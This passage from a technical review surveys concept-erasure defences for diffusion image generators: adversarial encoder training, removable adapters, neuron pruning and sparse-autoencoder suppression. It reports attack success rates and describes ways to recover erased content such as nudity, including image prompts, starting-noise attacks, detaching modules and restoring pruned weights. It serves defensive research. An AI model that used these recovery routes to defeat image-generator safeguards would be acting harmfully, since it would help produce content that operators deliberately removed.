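Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a defence that would recover what the harmless picture shows. They used FARE, an adversarial training method for CLIP's image encoder. With f* as the original encoder and f as the tuned one, FARE minimises

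max over x′ close to x of ‖f(x′) − f*(x)‖²

The search finds the small change to a picture x that moves its embedding furthest, and training pulls the changed picture's embedding back to the original encoder's embedding of x. This applies the min–max scheme of STEREO and AdvUnlearn to the encoder, but the loss does not include a concept to erase. Training leaves the denoiser and the adapter unchanged.

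The table shows results for adapters that use more detailed image features than the standard four vectors. Each figure in the first three rows is the highest from the tests with disguised pictures. Face similarity uses a face-recognition network to compare the output with the supplied face.

| Measure | Original encoder | FARE encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, NudeNet / safety checker | 82.2% / 94.8% | 9.3% / 33.8% |
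| SDXL, NudeNet / safety checker | 58.8% / 95.8% | 4.3% / 26.9% |
| Virtual try-on of clothes, NudeNet / safety checker | 56.2% / 83.3% | 1.2% / 7.8% |
| Harmless pictures that the checker flagged, SD 1.5, λ = 1 | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Similarity to a harmless face, SD 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Similarity to a harmless face, SDXL | 0.35 | 0.19 |

FARE greatly reduced recovery, even though the disguised pictures were altered by up to twice as much as those it was trained on. In the test with the standard adapter, its protection also depended less on λ than that of ESD-u or the negative prompt. However, FARE considerably reduces facial likeness. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained on ImageNet, which contains few faces. They suggest retraining the adapter to match the new encoder, and warn that unfamiliar kinds of disguise might still succeed.

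A more basic limit of FARE as a concept erasure method is that its loss trains the encoder to keep the explicit embedding of an openly explicit picture. It only prevents a harmless-looking picture from passing as an explicit one. For nudity, Chen and colleagues report FARE's results only with disguised pictures, but in their face-replacement test they also supplied an unwanted face openly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FARE reduced similarity to that face from 0.58 to 0.31, still far above the 0.08 that an unrelated face produced. Harmless faces lost likeness as well, so this drop probably reflects a general loss of detail.

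Other ways of protecting the encoder worked less well against stronger attacks. Diffpure, which cleans a picture with a diffusion model before encoding it, seemed about as good as FARE until the attack accounted for the randomness in the cleaning. When the encoder was kept secret, the safety checker at first flagged at most 29.3% of images, but it flagged 73.6% when the attack pictures were prepared on a better-chosen substitute encoder.

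### Erasing a concept from the adapter or the encoder

No published method appears to erase a concept from IP-Adapter's own projection or attention weights. The objective would be easy to state. With g as the adapter's mapping from a picture to its keys and values, and g* as the original version, training could minimise

‖g(x_concept) − g*(x_counterpart)‖² + ‖g(x_other) − g*(x_other)‖²

The first term gives a picture of the concept the same keys and values as its edited counterpart, and the second keeps the keys and values of other pictures unchanged. VisualErase already produces suitable pairs. Since W′_k and W′_v are small, training should take little computation. The lack of interest may be because anyone can undo the erasure by downloading a single file, the unmodified adapter, and using it instead.

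The closest published work is on generators that draw a particular person from a face embedding. Arc2Face, for example, takes a 512-number embedding from the face-recognition network ArcFace and always uses the same text prompt, so erasing a person's name would have no effect. Three methods from 2026 remove an identity at different points in such systems.

*PIU* (2026) adapts ESD to Arc2Face. ESD's target relies on the unconditional prediction, but Arc2Face still generates a generic face without a condition. Using that face as the target could change other attributes or damage the image. PIU therefore steers the forgotten identity towards a chosen anchor identity and adds a retention loss to preserve other identities.

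*IREU* (2026) erases the identity in the encoder's embedding space without changing the generator. The edited encoder then works without further training in every portrait generator that uses the same encoder. This also makes the defence easy to undo, because the original encoder can be put back into any of those generators.

A still smaller intervention sits between the encoder and the generator. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026) changes the face embedding x to

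x + U(Dx)

where D compresses 512 numbers to eight and U expands them again. With 8,192 trained weights in total, the adapter moves the forgotten person's embeddings towards those of another person. Further losses hold other identities in place, and the adapter processes every face, without first checking whose it is. The paper describes this as redirecting the identity pathway and not as erasing the generator's weights, which is accurate, because the generator can still draw the person from the original embedding.

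These methods suggest that image-side erasure is feasible for faces. A face-recognition network places pictures of one person close together, so changing a few embedding dimensions may be enough to redirect them. A concept such as nudity or Van Gogh's style would probably be harder to isolate in CLIP embeddings, which mix subject, style and setting.

### Editors that take pictures natively

Newer editors need no adapter. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes a transformer that edits a picture according to a text instruction. The developers started with a text-to-image model and continued training it on image-to-image examples. They used classifier-based filtering and adversarial training to prevent nonconsensual sexual images and sexual images of children. These measures were part of the model's own safety training. There appears to be no published test in which a concept was later erased from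 Kontext and then supplied as a picture.

Erasure is more advanced for the related text-to-image model FLUX.1 [dev]. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies ESD's target, with η = 2, to the velocity that such models predict. A second loss reduces the model's attention to the concept's word. When an erasure update would raise the retention loss by more than a set tolerance, the method corrects the update. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, the number of exposed body parts fell from 605 to 182, while FID rose only from 21.3 to 21.7. UCE left 173 exposed body parts but had an FID of 30.7. Adversarial prompts still often succeeded against EraseAnything++, at rates of 68.8% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 86.2% for ReFlux, an attack on this type of model.

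Fan and colleagues train small adapters on the projections that turn text into queries and keys. In Kontext, the supplied picture passes through separate image projections, so a similar edit would leave the picture's keys and values unchanged within a given layer, as with IP-Adapter. Unlike IP-Adapter, which computes two softmaxes and adds the results, FLUX models put text and image positions into a single softmax, in which all the shares add up to one.

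Suppose an image position gives 40% of its attention to the concept's word, 20% to other words and 40% to the supplied picture. If erasure only removes all attention to the concept's word, the picture's share rises to 67%. Reducing attention to the text could therefore strengthen the influence of a picture that shows the concept. This is only an inference from the formula, and real layers would adjust in other ways, but it is a reason to test text-only erasures on editors before relying on them.

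*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) states that no effective safety method existed for editing with multimodal diffusion transformers. It proposes a method for both generation and editing that locates unsafe information in the output positions and the joint attention, then restricts its flow. Unlike erasure of the text projections, this method accounts for information that enters through the input image as well as through the text.

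### Erasure in a removable module

Several methods store the erasure separately from the denoiser's weights. This makes it easy to reuse on customised models, of which there are a great many for Stable Diffusion. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, introduced SPM, one of the smallest such modules. For a layer that computes Wx, it gives

y = Wx + (v_regᵀ x) v_sig

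The vector v_reg measures how much of a learned pattern the input x contains, and the layer adds the correction v_sig in proportion to that amount. W does not change.

The training target is ESD's with a surrogate concept, such as a more general word, in place of the empty prompt. A retention loss keeps the predictions for randomly drawn text encodings close to the original ones. It draws an encoding c with a probability proportional to

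(1 − |cosine similarity of c and the concept|)^α

so it mostly protects distant concepts and leaves synonyms free to change. Because the retention loss uses text encodings alone, it needs no retention images.

The trained vectors can be reused in other models with the same layers. Lyu and colleagues tested seven models and estimate that reusing the modules is more than 160 times faster than erasing the concept from each model again. Several modules can run at once, and a gate γ multiplies each module's correction to limit interference between them. The gate equals either the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name in CLIP's text space or the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. For a long prompt that ends with "in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is only 0.46, but all the name's tokens are present, so γ is 1.

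The gate depends only on the text prompt. If a user supplies a Van Gogh painting with an empty prompt, no token matches and the gate should stay mostly closed, so the module that erases Van Gogh would do little to stop the image from restoring the style. Even opening the gate fully may not help, because the correction comes from training on text, and SPM did little to stop the text-free probe in the *TINA+* tests.

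HiRM puts the erasure in the text encoder, which many models share. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, train only the first block of CLIP's text encoder, where earlier work had located visual attributes. The loss, however, applies to the output of the last block:

(1/T) Σ ‖h_t − c r_t‖²

Here h_t is the final vector for token t of a prompt that names the concept, T is the number of tokens, r_t is a random direction and c sets its length. A second version replaces the random directions with the encoding of a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. For nudity, it uses the encoding of an explicit prompt minus an estimated nudity direction.

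On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the second version cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate at recovering nudity from 78.2% to 19.0%, and the CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.306. Lee and colleagues then moved the encoder trained with random directions to FLUX.1 [dev] without further training:

| Defence on FLUX.1 [dev] | Ring-A-Bell prompts, shortest set | MMA-Diffusion prompts | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
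| None | 88.4% | 25.4% | 0.308 |
| HiRM | 37.9% | 9.7% | 0.308 |
| ESD | 41.1% | 7.1% | 0.307 |
| ESD and HiRM | 12.6% | 3.3% | 0.306 |
| EraseAnything | 29.5% | 6.6% | 0.305 |
| EraseAnything and HiRM | 3.2% | 2.5% | 0.305 |

The transfer is only partial, probably because FLUX also encodes the prompt with a second text encoder, T5, which HiRM does not edit. Combining HiRM with an edited denoiser works much better than either defence alone, but it can degrade other content. When Lee and colleagues combined a nudity-erasing encoder with a denoiser that had 50 celebrities erased, recognition of the celebrities it should have kept fell from 88.5% to 79.3%.

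An image prompt bypasses HiRM because its features never enter the text encoder. It also bypasses *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which redirects the embeddings of unsafe prompts and leaves the generator unmodified. *GRACE* (2026) has a better chance in principle, because it adds small convolutional adapters to the denoiser's internal features, which include whatever an image prompt has contributed. *ForceForget* (2026) places its adapter on the text key and value projections and reports that the erasure carries over to image-to-image tasks. However, such tasks can include a text prompt, and the adapter does not fit FLUX without modification.

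Separate modules have one advantage over edited weights when people customise a model, because a service can attach a module again after each round of fine-tuning. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning partly reversed safety edits in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. On FLUX, 12 of the 43 images that people had judged safe after the edit lost that label after fine-tuning. The service would still need to check that the reattached module works on the changed model.

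Anyone who holds the weights can remove these modules without any training. Leaving out SPM's vectors restores the original layer exactly, and replacing HiRM's encoder with the public CLIP encoder restores the original text vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore intend HiRM for deployments that a provider or platform controls. A distributor could merge SPM into the weights by publishing W + v_sig v_regᵀ in place of W, leaving no separate file to delete. But a user could still download the original W where it is public, and merging would remove the gate that limits SPM's effect on other images.

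## Removing neurons that produce the concept

Deleting neurons changes the model itself, so nobody can undo the erasure by detaching an adapter. Deletion could also protect against every kind of input. If the denoiser needs certain neurons to draw a church, it should fail to draw one without them, whether the input is a prompt, a photograph or a starting latent.

The argument depends on finding the right neurons. Most pruning methods identify them by comparing the model's activity on different prompts. They may therefore find the neurons that turn the word "church" into a picture of a church but miss others that restore a church from a noisy picture.

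### How ConceptPrune chooses what to delete

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) prunes the feed-forward networks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The U-Net has 16 of these networks, each after a pair of attention layers. The first layer of each network turns the image features at each position into the activations of many hidden neurons, and the second layer combines those activations into an output. The networks receive no direct text input, so the contributions of a text prompt, an image prompt and a latent all pass through the same neurons.

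The method runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", from the same starting noise. For the connection from hidden neuron j to output i, with weight W_ij, it computes an importance score:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖h_j‖

Here ‖h_j‖ is the square root of the neuron's summed squared activations over all prompts and image positions. A connection scores highly if it has a large weight and carries a lot of activity. The score comes from Wanda, which shrinks language models by deleting the lowest-scoring connections, whereas ConceptPrune deletes the highest-scoring ones.

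At each denoising step, a connection qualifies if it is in the top 2% for its output on the concept prompts and scores higher on them than on the plain prompts. ConceptPrune then sets to zero every connection that qualifies at any of the first ten of 50 steps. For nudity, it uses the top 1% and nine steps. This removes less than 3% of the weights in the second layers, or about 0.12% of the whole model, and requires no training.

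### An example with two neurons

Suppose neurons A and B feed the same output, and both connections are in the top 2% on the concept prompts. For simplicity, each neuron has only two activations per set of prompts.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Activations, concept prompts | 3 and 4 | 6 and 8 |
| Score, concept prompts | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 |
| Activations, plain prompts | 0.6 and 0.8 | 6.6 and 8.8 |
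| Score, plain prompts | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 |
| Result | Deleted | Kept |

B has the higher score on the concept prompts, but it is even more active without the concept, so its connection stays.

The weight is the same in both scores, so the comparison between them depends only on which set of prompts makes the neuron more active, however small the difference. If B's activity on the concept prompts were 11.1 instead of 10, its score would be 5.55 and the connection would be removed, although B is almost as active without the concept. This may be one reason erasing English springers also removed a few related dog breeds.

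The ten-step window could matter for image-to-image editing, which often starts after the steps that ConceptPrune examines. The deleted connections stay deleted at later steps, but the selection does not account for neurons that matter only then.

### Results with prompts

Chavhan and colleagues compared ConceptPrune with ESD and UCE. The adversarial prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk, and the unedited model has an FID of 14.5.

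| Measure | ESD | UCE | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in images with nudity, I2P prompts | 88.0% | 85.6% | 94.1% |
| Erased object still recognised, average of ten | 12.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Other objects still recognised | 66.9% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial prompts, Van Gogh | 32% | 94% | 2% |
| Adversarial prompts, church | 60% | 68% | 22.2% |
| Adversarial prompts, nudity | 76.1% | 93.2% | 64.8% |
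| FID after erasing an artist's style | 15.9 | 15.7 | 16.9 |

ConceptPrune seems to resist attacks well for Van Gogh's style but poorly for nudity. In the original tests, attacks succeeded about 22% of the time on average across six concepts. Li and colleagues, who devised the attack that searches over starting noise, later measured 61% for the same concepts and kind of attack. Their detectors were more lenient, counting an image as Van Gogh's style whenever he was among a classifier's ten most likely artists, which probably explains part of the gap.

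*Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a newer pruning method, corrects some of the weaknesses in how connections are selected. It prunes a connection only if its average score on the concept prompts exceeds its average on the plain prompts by more than one standard deviation. It also scores connections at all 50 steps and favours those that respond at many of them. When erasing several concepts at once, it keeps any connection that a large share of those concepts use, because such a connection probably supports image generation in general.

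After Deng and colleagues erased five object classes together, a classifier still recognised them in 2.1% of images, compared with 2.7% for ConceptPrune. The classifier recognised five other classes in 76.7% of images, compared with 52.4% for ConceptPrune and about 94% before erasure. On I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 32, while ConceptPrune left 148. The method deletes less than 0.3% of the model. These experiments all used ordinary prompts, so they do not show whether better selection also makes the erased concepts harder to recover.

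### Learning the mask from finished pictures

*ConceptPrune* and *Forget-It-All* score neurons by their activity, which may not reflect their effect on the picture. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead train a mask that switches neurons off, and judge the mask only by the finished output. They tested the method mainly on FLUX.1 [schnell], a transformer with 12 billion weights.

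They start from a goal about probabilities: a picture generated for the concept's prompt c should give little evidence of c. By Bayes' rule,

log p(c | x) = log p(x | c) − log p(x) + log p(c)

The last term is constant. They approximate p(x) with the original model's distribution of pictures for an empty prompt, which assumes that the mask changes the model only slightly. Minimising the average then brings the new model's distribution of pictures for c close to the original model's distribution for an empty prompt, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

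Treating the picture that the deterministic sampler makes from a starting latent z_T as the centre of a narrow Gaussian turns an upper bound on the divergence into a squared distance. With G for the whole sampling process and c′ for a neutral prompt, the loss is

‖G_θ(z_T, c) − G_θ*(z_T, ∅)‖² + β‖G_θ(z_T, c′) − G_θ*(z_T, c′)‖²

The second term is the retention loss. The loss does not depend on the intermediate steps, so the model can produce an acceptable picture through any sequence of steps, whereas ESD constrains every step it trains on. However, each update must send gradients back through the full generation. To save memory, the method stores only the result of each step and recomputes the rest when needed.

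During training, each neuron's mask value can lie between 0 and 1. Afterwards, the method rounds the values to 0 or 1, so every neuron is either on or off for all inputs. Training takes 400 updates with 20 prompts about the concept.

| Prompts | Original | ESD | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ordinary prompts | 64% | 22% | 4% |
| Nudity, I2P | 30% | 23% | 9% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell, three sets | 79–83% | 45–59% | 12–19% |
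| Nudity, P4D adversarial prompts | 47% | 36% | 19% |
| Guns, knives and drugs | 100% | 78% | 43% |
| Fictional characters | 100% | 81% | 10% |

Erasing nudity raised FID on 5,000 captions only from 40.4 to 41.3 and lowered the CLIP score from 0.31 to 0.29. Small objects such as guns were much harder to erase. The adversarial prompts came from public collections and had not been optimised against the masked model, so this is an easier test than UnlearnDiffAtk.

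The choice of neurons also mattered greatly. Masking only feed-forward neurons, the kind that ConceptPrune targets, left nudity in 58% of images and raised FID to 65.3. Masking only the normalisation layers left it in 28%, and masking both gave the 4% in the table. With eight training prompts instead of 20, the rate was 29%. These large differences suggest that the training finds one of many workable sets of neurons rather than a fixed set that is always needed to produce the concept.

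The mask still depends on text. The model receives every example of the concept as a prompt with random starting noise, and the target is the picture for an empty prompt. The loss does not penalise the model for restoring the concept from a picture. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not test image or latent inputs, and they show only example pictures for SDXL, the one other model they tried.

### Functional localisation

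Li and colleagues also developed CeFlune, an erasure method based on functional localisation, a procedure from brain research. Functional localisation compares scans of a person performing a task with scans of the same person at rest, and attributes the task to the regions that differ. In CeFlune, the concept's prompt corresponds to the task and an empty prompt corresponds to rest.

What Li and colleagues call a "Unit Neuron" is a whole linear layer. They measure its response at each denoising step as ψ(output) − ψ(input), where ψ is approximately

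ψ(h) = Σ|h_n| / √(Σh_n²)

This ratio measures how evenly activity spreads over the entries of h, regardless of how strong the activity is. Averaging over 60 random starts gives two curves per layer, one for each prompt. CeFlune selects a layer if the two curves are not significantly correlated. For parachutes, it selected six of the 264 linear layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and those six hold about 1% of the weights.

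CeFlune then retrains the selected layers instead of deleting them. It uses a version of ESD's negative guidance that sets only the direction of the prediction for the concept's prompt. A prediction with the right direction but the wrong length can still lean towards the concept, so a repulsion loss pushes the prediction away from it. Other losses preserve the parts of the prediction unrelated to the concept and keep the selected layers' responses close to their resting values.

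Averaged over six concepts, CeFlune reduced the share of images showing the erased concept from 85.8% to 3.2%, compared with 11.8% for ConceptPrune. CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 24.57, but to 19.58 when the concept was parachutes. Li and colleagues also adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3, where it removed nearly all the concepts but ruined the model, lowering its CLIP score from 25.4 to 15.2. CeFlune scored 24.8 on Stable Diffusion 3, so retraining transferred to the newer architecture much better than ConceptPrune's method.

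### Recovery through images and starting noise

Li and colleagues also attacked the erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 through three kinds of input. Their own attack targets the starting noise and begins with latents from real pictures of the concept. They count it as successful if a detector finds the concept in any of 30 candidate images.

| Attack | ESD | ConceptPrune | STEREO | CeFlune |
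|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts (UnlearnDiffAtk) | 58.1% | 61.3% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Image input (RECALL) | 85.6% | 73.5% | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| Starting noise | 94.2% | 69.0% | 59.6% | 43.5% |

ConceptPrune is no better than ESD against adversarial prompts, but it is clearly better against attacks that use images or starting noise. This fits the idea that deleting neurons also affects inputs that bypass the text. The protection is modest, because about seven in ten attempts still succeed. STEREO, which deletes no neurons, does better against all three attacks.

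CeFlune has the lowest rates for images and starting noise, and its ablation helps to separate the effect of finding the right layers from the effect of retraining them:

| Change to the model | Concept in ordinary images | Recovery by starting noise | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the selected layers (CeFlune) | 3.2% | 43.5% | 24.6 |
| Retraining the same number of random layers | 32.9% | 88.6% | 25.1 |
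| Setting the selected layers' weights to zero | 12.5% | 88.3% | 21.5 |
| CeFlune without the repulsion loss | 28.4% | 95.6% | 25.8 |

Choosing the right layers clearly helps, but deleting them protects no better than retraining random ones and damages the model more. Deleting whole layers is much cruder than removing individual connections, as ConceptPrune does, so the comparison does not rule out finer pruning.

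A recovery rate of 43.5% is still high, and CeFlune's training may explain why. Its noisy latents come from neutral pictures, so the model is never trained on latents that show the concept. The losses also constrain only the prediction for the concept's prompt, not the unconditional prediction. Starting from an inverted latent with an empty prompt would test this directly, but Li and colleagues did not try that or an image-prompt adapter.

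### Whether a concept has its own neurons

The strongest evidence against the idea that a fixed set of neurons produces a concept comes from research on memorised images, which are training images that a model reproduces almost exactly. Two papers had reported that pruning could remove them. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced them to individual neurons, and *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) found that different sets of memorised prompts led to largely the same neurons.

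*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) retested both kinds of pruning with learned embeddings in place of the original captions. After pruning with the Wanda score, the captions no longer reproduced any of the images, but learned embeddings recovered 72% of them. After pruning with NeMo, learned embeddings recovered 99%. Embeddings learned in the same way reproduced almost none of the images that the model had not memorised, so the embeddings did not simply store the images.

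Kowalczuk and colleagues then learned 100 embeddings for a single image, each from a different random start. All reproduced the image, but the activations they caused differed about as much as those caused by prompts for different images. When the researchers repeated the Wanda selection for each embedding, the overlap between the chosen weights, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.6 in most layers. The weights that seem responsible for an image therefore depend on the input used to find them.

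Deleting 10% of the weights in the pruned layers instead of 1% did remove the images but badly damaged the model. Adversarial training of the whole denoiser worked better, cutting recovery to 2% without raising FID. Kowalczuk and colleagues treat memorised images as a separate problem from concept erasure, and nobody seems to have repeated the overlap test for a concept such as "church". But a concept covers many more pictures than a single memorised image, so there is little reason to expect it to occupy a more compact set of weights.

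Concepts also share units. Li and colleagues selected units for 40 concepts and found overlaps as high as 0.71 between some pairs from different categories. After ConceptPrune erased Van Gogh, 39% of the images that should have shown five other artists' styles did not, compared with 6% for the original model. With CeFlune the figure was 23%, but the CLIP score for those images fell from 31.5 to 24.9, whereas with ConceptPrune it fell only to 28.4.

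The remaining units can compensate for deleted ones after very little training. Li and colleagues froze several erased models and trained small adapters in their attention layers on pictures in Van Gogh's style. After 100 updates with one picture each, the style appeared in more than 80% of ConceptPrune's images, although the deleted feed-forward connections were still missing. It appeared in all of CeFlune's images, but in only 27.5% of AdvUnlearn's.

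Deletion can help someone recover the concept, because the positions of the zeros reveal where its weights were. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Roots Beneath the Cut*. Using no data or retraining, they raised recognition of 12 erased object classes from an average of 8% to 54%, compared with 93% before pruning. This challenges Chavhan and colleagues' suggestion that pruned models could be distributed without the risk of users removing the safeguard. Zhang, Ding and colleagues propose filling the gaps with small random values to hide the positions. This could help if the original weights are secret, but anyone can download those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and put the deleted values back.

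## Removing sparse-autoencoder features

Pruning deletes neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activations into a much larger set of features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as ears or paws. A defence can therefore suppress the features of one concept without changing the generator's weights.

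### From activations to features

Let x be the activation at one position in the image, a vector of d numbers. The encoder converts it into n feature values, where n is much larger than d:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b is a learned offset. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space, so x̂ is b plus a weighted sum of at most k of these directions.

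Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. A common loss for this is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

where a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. With TopK, the choice of k fixes the sparsity, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error. An auxiliary loss revives features that have stopped activating.

### How SAeUron finds and suppresses a concept

Cywiński and Deja (2025) apply this to the denoiser in *SAeUron*. Their main tests use UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object in 50 styles, and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on it. To decide where to put the autoencoder, they switched off the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time. Switching off one block in the second half of the network removed almost all the style from pictures. Switching off the preceding block degraded objects the most, although they remained visible.

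Each of these two blocks has its own autoencoder, trained on activations from every denoising step. The encoder expands each activation from 1,280 entries to 20,480 features, of which an average of 32 are active per position. Training on one GPU took 28 hours for objects and 59 hours for styles, but the same autoencoder can then be reused for many concepts.

To find a concept's features, Cywiński and Deja compare pictures generated from prompts that name the concept with pictures from other prompts. At each denoising step, feature i receives the score

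μ_i(with) / Σ_j μ_j(with) − μ_i(without) / Σ_j μ_j(without)

where μ_i is the feature's average value over one of the two sets. A feature scores highly if it accounts for a larger share of all activity when the concept is present. Most features score close to zero. The method selects the few with the highest scores, after discarding features that almost never activate or activate unusually often.

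During generation, the autoencoder encodes the activation at every position. Wherever a selected feature exceeds its average over the whole validation set, SAeUron replaces its value z_i with

γ μ_i(with) z_i

and decodes the result. The multiplier γ is negative, so the change goes beyond removing the feature and pushes the activation in the opposite direction. For styles, one feature and γ = −1 were enough. Objects needed between one and 30 features and multipliers between −5 and −30, which Cywiński and Deja tuned separately for each object.

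### Suppressing one feature

Suppose a feature has an average value of 0.5 in pictures of dogs and 0.02 in other pictures, and the averages of all features add up to 10 in both sets. Its score is 0.5/10 − 0.02/10 = 0.048, which few features reach. The feature's average value over the whole validation set is 0.04.

At one position in a new picture, the feature has a value of 2. Its decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the offset and all other features add up to (1.0, 0.5).

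| Treatment | Feature value | Rebuilt activation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (2.2, 2.1) | 3.0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| γ = −1 | −1 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 |
| γ = −20 | −20 | (−11.0, −15.5) | 19.0 |

At a background position where the feature's value is 0.03, nothing changes, because 0.03 is below the average. The multiplier SAeUron actually uses for dogs is −20. In this example, it would make the activation six times as long and nearly reverse its direction. The later layers may never have received such an activation in training.

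### Results with prompts

The table shows how often the benchmark's classifiers no longer recognised the erased concept, and how often they still recognised everything else. Cywiński and Deja took the figures for the other methods from the benchmark.

| Measure | ESD | UCE | SalUn | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style erased | 98.6% | 98.4% | 86.3% | 95.8% |
| Other styles kept | 81.0% | 60.2% | 90.4% | 99.1% |
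| Objects kept after erasing a style | 94.0% | 47.7% | 95.1% | 99.4% |
| Object erased | 92.2% | 94.3% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
| Other objects kept | 55.8% | 39.4% | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| Styles kept after erasing an object | 44.2% | 34.7% | 99.6% | 95.6% |

SAeUron has the best balance for styles, but SalUn does better on all three measures for objects. SAeUron's average for objects also combines very different results. After erasure, the classifier still recognised humans in 91% of images, statues in 73% and trees in 67%, but frogs and jellyfish in none.

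One autoencoder can suppress several concepts at once. When Cywiński and Deja suppressed 49 of the 50 styles together, the erased styles disappeared in 99.3% of images and the remaining style was still recognisable in 96.7%. An autoencoder trained on only half the styles suppressed the styles it had not seen in 51% of images, compared with nearly 100% for the others.

For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained another autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ordinary captions plus the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". The number of exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts fell from 743 to 18, while FID rose only from 14.0 to 14.4. The method hardly affected more abstract concepts. Across all the I2P categories, which include hate, harassment and violence, the share of inappropriate images fell from 46.9% to 44.6%. They attribute this to the fact that the features mostly represent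 visible parts of things.

Resistance to adversarial prompts varies in a similar way. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity for only 1.4% of 143 prompts, compared with 21.1% against AdvUnlearn, and it had little effect on erased styles. Objects were much more vulnerable. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack reduced the share of successful object erasures from 83.7% to 34.2%.

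Cywiński and Deja dispute that such results show real recovery. In their object test, the average CLIP score between the image and the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after a successful attack. They argue that SAeUron removes the object without putting anything in its place, so the classifier's top prediction is close to random and is sometimes the erased class by chance. This is plausible, but it also means that some images counted as successful erasures before the attack may have shown nothing recognisable.

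### Damage to the picture

Cassano and colleagues found that strong suppression can push activations outside their original range. With a typical multiplier, this happened to 27.6% of the values SAeUron produced. A vision-language model found visible artefacts, such as grey patches, in 57% of SAeUron's images, compared with 2% without erasure. People may notice more artefacts than an automatic judge does. On a set of 150 images, annotators saw artefacts in 90.7% of those made with a related method, SAEmnesia, while the automatic judge found them in 39.5%.

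Their alternative, patch embedding replacement, uses the autoencoder only to locate the concept. Wherever a selected feature exceeds its average, the method replaces the activations there and at neighbouring positions with activations from random positions where it did not detect the concept. It needs no multiplier, and every copied activation comes from the denoiser itself.

| Method | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Images with artefacts | Object erased, adversarial prompts |
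|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% | 34.2% |
| SAeUron's features, with replacement | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% | 28.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% | 57.5% |
| SAEmnesia's features, with replacement | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% | 56.2% |

Replacement makes much cleaner pictures but doesn't make the erasure more robust. It needs positions without the concept to copy from, and if the concept fills the whole feature map, the method uses random noise instead. In a close-up photograph supplied by a user, the concept could nearly fill the map.

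The SAeUron figures in this table differ from those Cywiński and Deja reported, possibly because of different settings, and this affects how large later improvements look. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which shares some authors with the replacement method, uses labels during training to tie each concept to a single feature. It reports a gain of 9.2 percentage points over SAeUron in the average of the three object measures. The gain would be about 1.6 points against Cywiński and Deja's own figures.

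### Concepts that share features

The reconstruction loss does not train the autoencoder to keep concepts apart. Labels are one response to this problem, which also limits SAeUron. When Cywiński and Deja erased cats, recognition of dogs fell to zero and of rabbits to 3%. They traced part of the damage to one feature that responds to the heads of both cats and dogs and was selected for both animals during the first ten denoising steps.

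Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, change the training instead of assigning one feature per concept. Their method, SAEParate, averages the feature values over the parts of the picture that attend to the concept's words, and scales the result to length one. For two samples i and j of the same concept, it adds the loss

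−log [exp(u_i · u_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i · u_k / τ)]

where u is the scaled average, the sum runs over all other samples in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the closest samples count. The loss falls when samples of one concept have similar feature patterns and samples of different concepts do not. This makes it easier to remove "dogs in cartoon style" without damaging flowers in the same style. The grouping relies on prompts and labels, so better separation doesn't by itself make the features respond to a concept that arrives as an image.

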